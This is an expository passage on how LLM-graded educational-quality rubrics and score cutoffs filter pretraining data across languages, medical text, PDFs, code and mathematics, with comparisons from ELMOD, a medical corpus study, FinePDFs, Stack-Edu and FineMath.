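Few teams have published a comparison of several cutoffs on the educational scale for languages other than English. Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Device*, compared cutoffs for ELMOD, a German and English model with 2.7 billion parameters that runs on phones. They translated the rubric into German, widened its opening to include secondary schools, and added two rules: a text that is mainly a table of contents or an outline gets 0, and so does a single word or an unintelligible string. Mistral-Small-24B graded 1.4 million documents, and the team trained a linear regression on the same embedding model FineWeb-Edu uses.

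In one crawl snapshot, 17% of the German words scored at least 2 and 4% scored at least 3. FineWeb-Edu's shares are about twice as high, at 36% and about 8% of tokens, probably because its scores are rounded, which makes its cutoffs of 2 and 3 really 1.5 and 2.5. Gold and colleagues evidently don't round, since they work with bands such as 1.5 to 2. If the English share falls by the same percentage with each equal rise in the cutoff, unrounded cutoffs of 2 and 3 would keep about 18% and 4% of English tokens, almost the same as in German. The close match may be partly luck, since the graders and the earlier cleaning differ.

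The team trained a model on 20 billion tokens at each cutoff and averaged the results on German versions of ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU. A cutoff of 1 was no better than no cutoff, 2 was measurably better, and 3 brought no further gain. They chose 2, which lies halfway between 2 and 3 on FineWeb-Edu's rounded scale. The results are useful support for the score in another language, although the differences appear only in a chart and each cutoff seems to have had a single run.

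Another of their models was trained on rejected text and did worst of all. The hand-written rules had rejected this text before any classifier scored it, so the result is evidence for the rules and not for the educational score. Even that model kept improving during training, so the rejected text had some value.

Gold and colleagues also had Qwen3-8B rewrite pages that had just missed the cutoff, with scores between 1.5 and 2, as textbooks for experts, textbooks for children, or blog posts. A model trained only on the rewritten text did about as well as those trained on pages scoring at least 2 or 3. They didn't train a model on the same pages before rewriting, so the result doesn't show whether better teaching made the difference. For blog posts, they also told Qwen to make something up from the keywords if a page had too little content, so the new text may contain facts, or errors, that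 the old pages lacked.

### A medical 3

Changing the subject can alter the scale more than changing the language. Huang and colleagues rewrote the rubric for medical students and health professionals. A page earns its five points in turn for:

1. having at least some medical information
2. being usable, with little irrelevant material
3. being specific and dense in medical content
4. having a coherent structure
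5. offering expert synthesis or guidance that a reader can act on.

Suppose one page is a leaflet that teaches eight-year-olds to wash their hands, with pictures and a quiz, and another is a hospital guideline on adjusting a blood thinner for patients with kidney disease. Under FineWeb-Edu's rubric, the leaflet could earn a 4, while the guideline might get a 2 because nothing in it belongs to a school curriculum. Under the medical rubric, the guideline could earn a 5 and the leaflet perhaps a 2.

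More than half of the words in the medical pages from the French part of FineWeb2 are in documents scoring at least 3. On the general English web, FineWeb-Edu's classifier gives scores that high to about 8% of tokens. Part of the gap comes from counting words instead of documents. Only 31% of the medical documents score at least 3, so the longer ones evidently score higher. But 31% is still about four times the share of Hugging Face's held-out web pages that its classifier scored at least 3.

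Huang and colleagues also changed the pool of pages. Before grading, they used a topic classifier to keep only pages about health, which removed about 95% of the French documents. They credit this step with raising quality. The rubric, the grader and the language changed at the same time, so these figures don't show how much each change contributed.

A cutoff of 3 is therefore loose relative to the medical pages but very strict relative to the whole crawl. It keeps 31% of the health documents, which make up 5.3% of the French documents, so about 1.6% of the original documents remain. A developer can't work out the 31% or the 1.6% from the cutoff alone.

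The medical classifier is also more reliable at the top of the scale than FineWeb-Edu's. It correctly identified 57% of the pages that the grader gave a 5, whereas FineWeb-Edu's found one in 125. Two likely reasons are that the top grade was much more common in the medical data, at about one page in 18, and that the team fine-tuned the whole encoder instead of freezing it.

The educational score was a fairly weak filter for the team's own purpose. They were training encoders, which learn to fill in missing words and then label medical text, so they also measured the share of each document's characters that belong to medical terms. They ranked the filters on seven tasks by how often each beat the others. Unfiltered medical text won 45% of these comparisons, an educational cutoff of 4 won 40%, and a cutoff of 10% medical terms won 66%. Combining the two cutoffs won 69%. A second measure, based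 on the size of the differences, favoured the educational cutoff of 4 over no filter, but with wide margins of error. What counts as good text depends on what the model has to do, and medical terminology helps these encoders more than educational quality does.

### PDFs

Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) describes a corpus of about 3 trillion tokens from PDF files, which are typically longer and denser than web pages. Many of the files are reports, government papers and manuals. The team tested four rubrics, using Qwen3-235B to label about 300,000 samples for each. The classifier scored the first 2,048 tokens of each document. For longer documents, it also scored the last 2,048 and used the higher score.

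| Rubric | Scale | Cutoff | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu's school rubric | 0 to 5 | 1.5 | 93.5% |
| Instructions, questions and answers | 0 to 5 | 3.5 | 87.7% |
| Educational value with no limit on difficulty | 0 to 5 | 3.5 | 80.3% |
| Accuracy of the text extraction | 0 to 3 | 2.5 | 64.2% |

A cutoff of 1.5 on PDFs removes about as much as FineWeb-Edu's cutoff of 3 removes from the web, although the rubrics are almost identical. A cutoff of 3 would have left very little of the PDF data. Low scores are expected because few government reports resemble a school lesson, but a stricter grader could also produce them.

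The school rubric also gave the best benchmark results. The rubric that rewards advanced research did about as well as no filter, and got worse at stricter cutoffs. Hugging Face suggests this is because none of its tests require graduate-level knowledge. If so, the school rubric did best because it suits school-like tests, and the result may not hold for a model meant to read technical reports. The rubrics also removed different amounts of text, but the team found that the school rubric still beat the second-best rubric, the one for instructions and answers, when the two removed similar amounts.

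For the final educational version, the team dropped fixed score cutoffs and kept the top 10% of documents in each of 70 languages. This avoids calibrating the score for every language, but it assumes that a tenth of the PDFs in each language are worth keeping. It can also leave too little text. The Arabic and Chinese portions had too few tokens for a 99-billion-token test run.

The developers used the model-graded score from the instruction rubric differently, as a spam filter for English PDFs. These PDFs include many fakes, stuffed with keywords to attract people looking for free books. The fakes score below 1, at the bottom of the scale, and removing them took out 13.8% of the documents.

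### Code and mathematics

The requirement for the first point can also vary. Hugging Face's rubric for Python files gives one point to any valid program, even one with no educational value, such as a configuration file. Higher scores require practical concepts, good structure and comments, and finally step-by-step explanations. A 3 for code is therefore counted from a different baseline than a 3 for a web page.

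The *SmolLM2* report describes Stack-Edu, a code dataset filtered with a separate classifier for each of 15 programming languages. Its developers kept files scoring at least 3, except in Java, where a cutoff of 2 worked better.

For FineMath, the same team changed the rubric to favour step-by-step mathematical reasoning at about middle-school and high-school level. They released one version with a cutoff of 3, which has 34 billion tokens, and another with a cutoff of 4, which has about 10 billion. A cutoff of 4 is impractical for FineWeb-Edu, but here it leaves enough tokens for a late stage of pretraining, though too few for a whole run. IMU-1 used its strictest selections of mathematics and code in a late stage.
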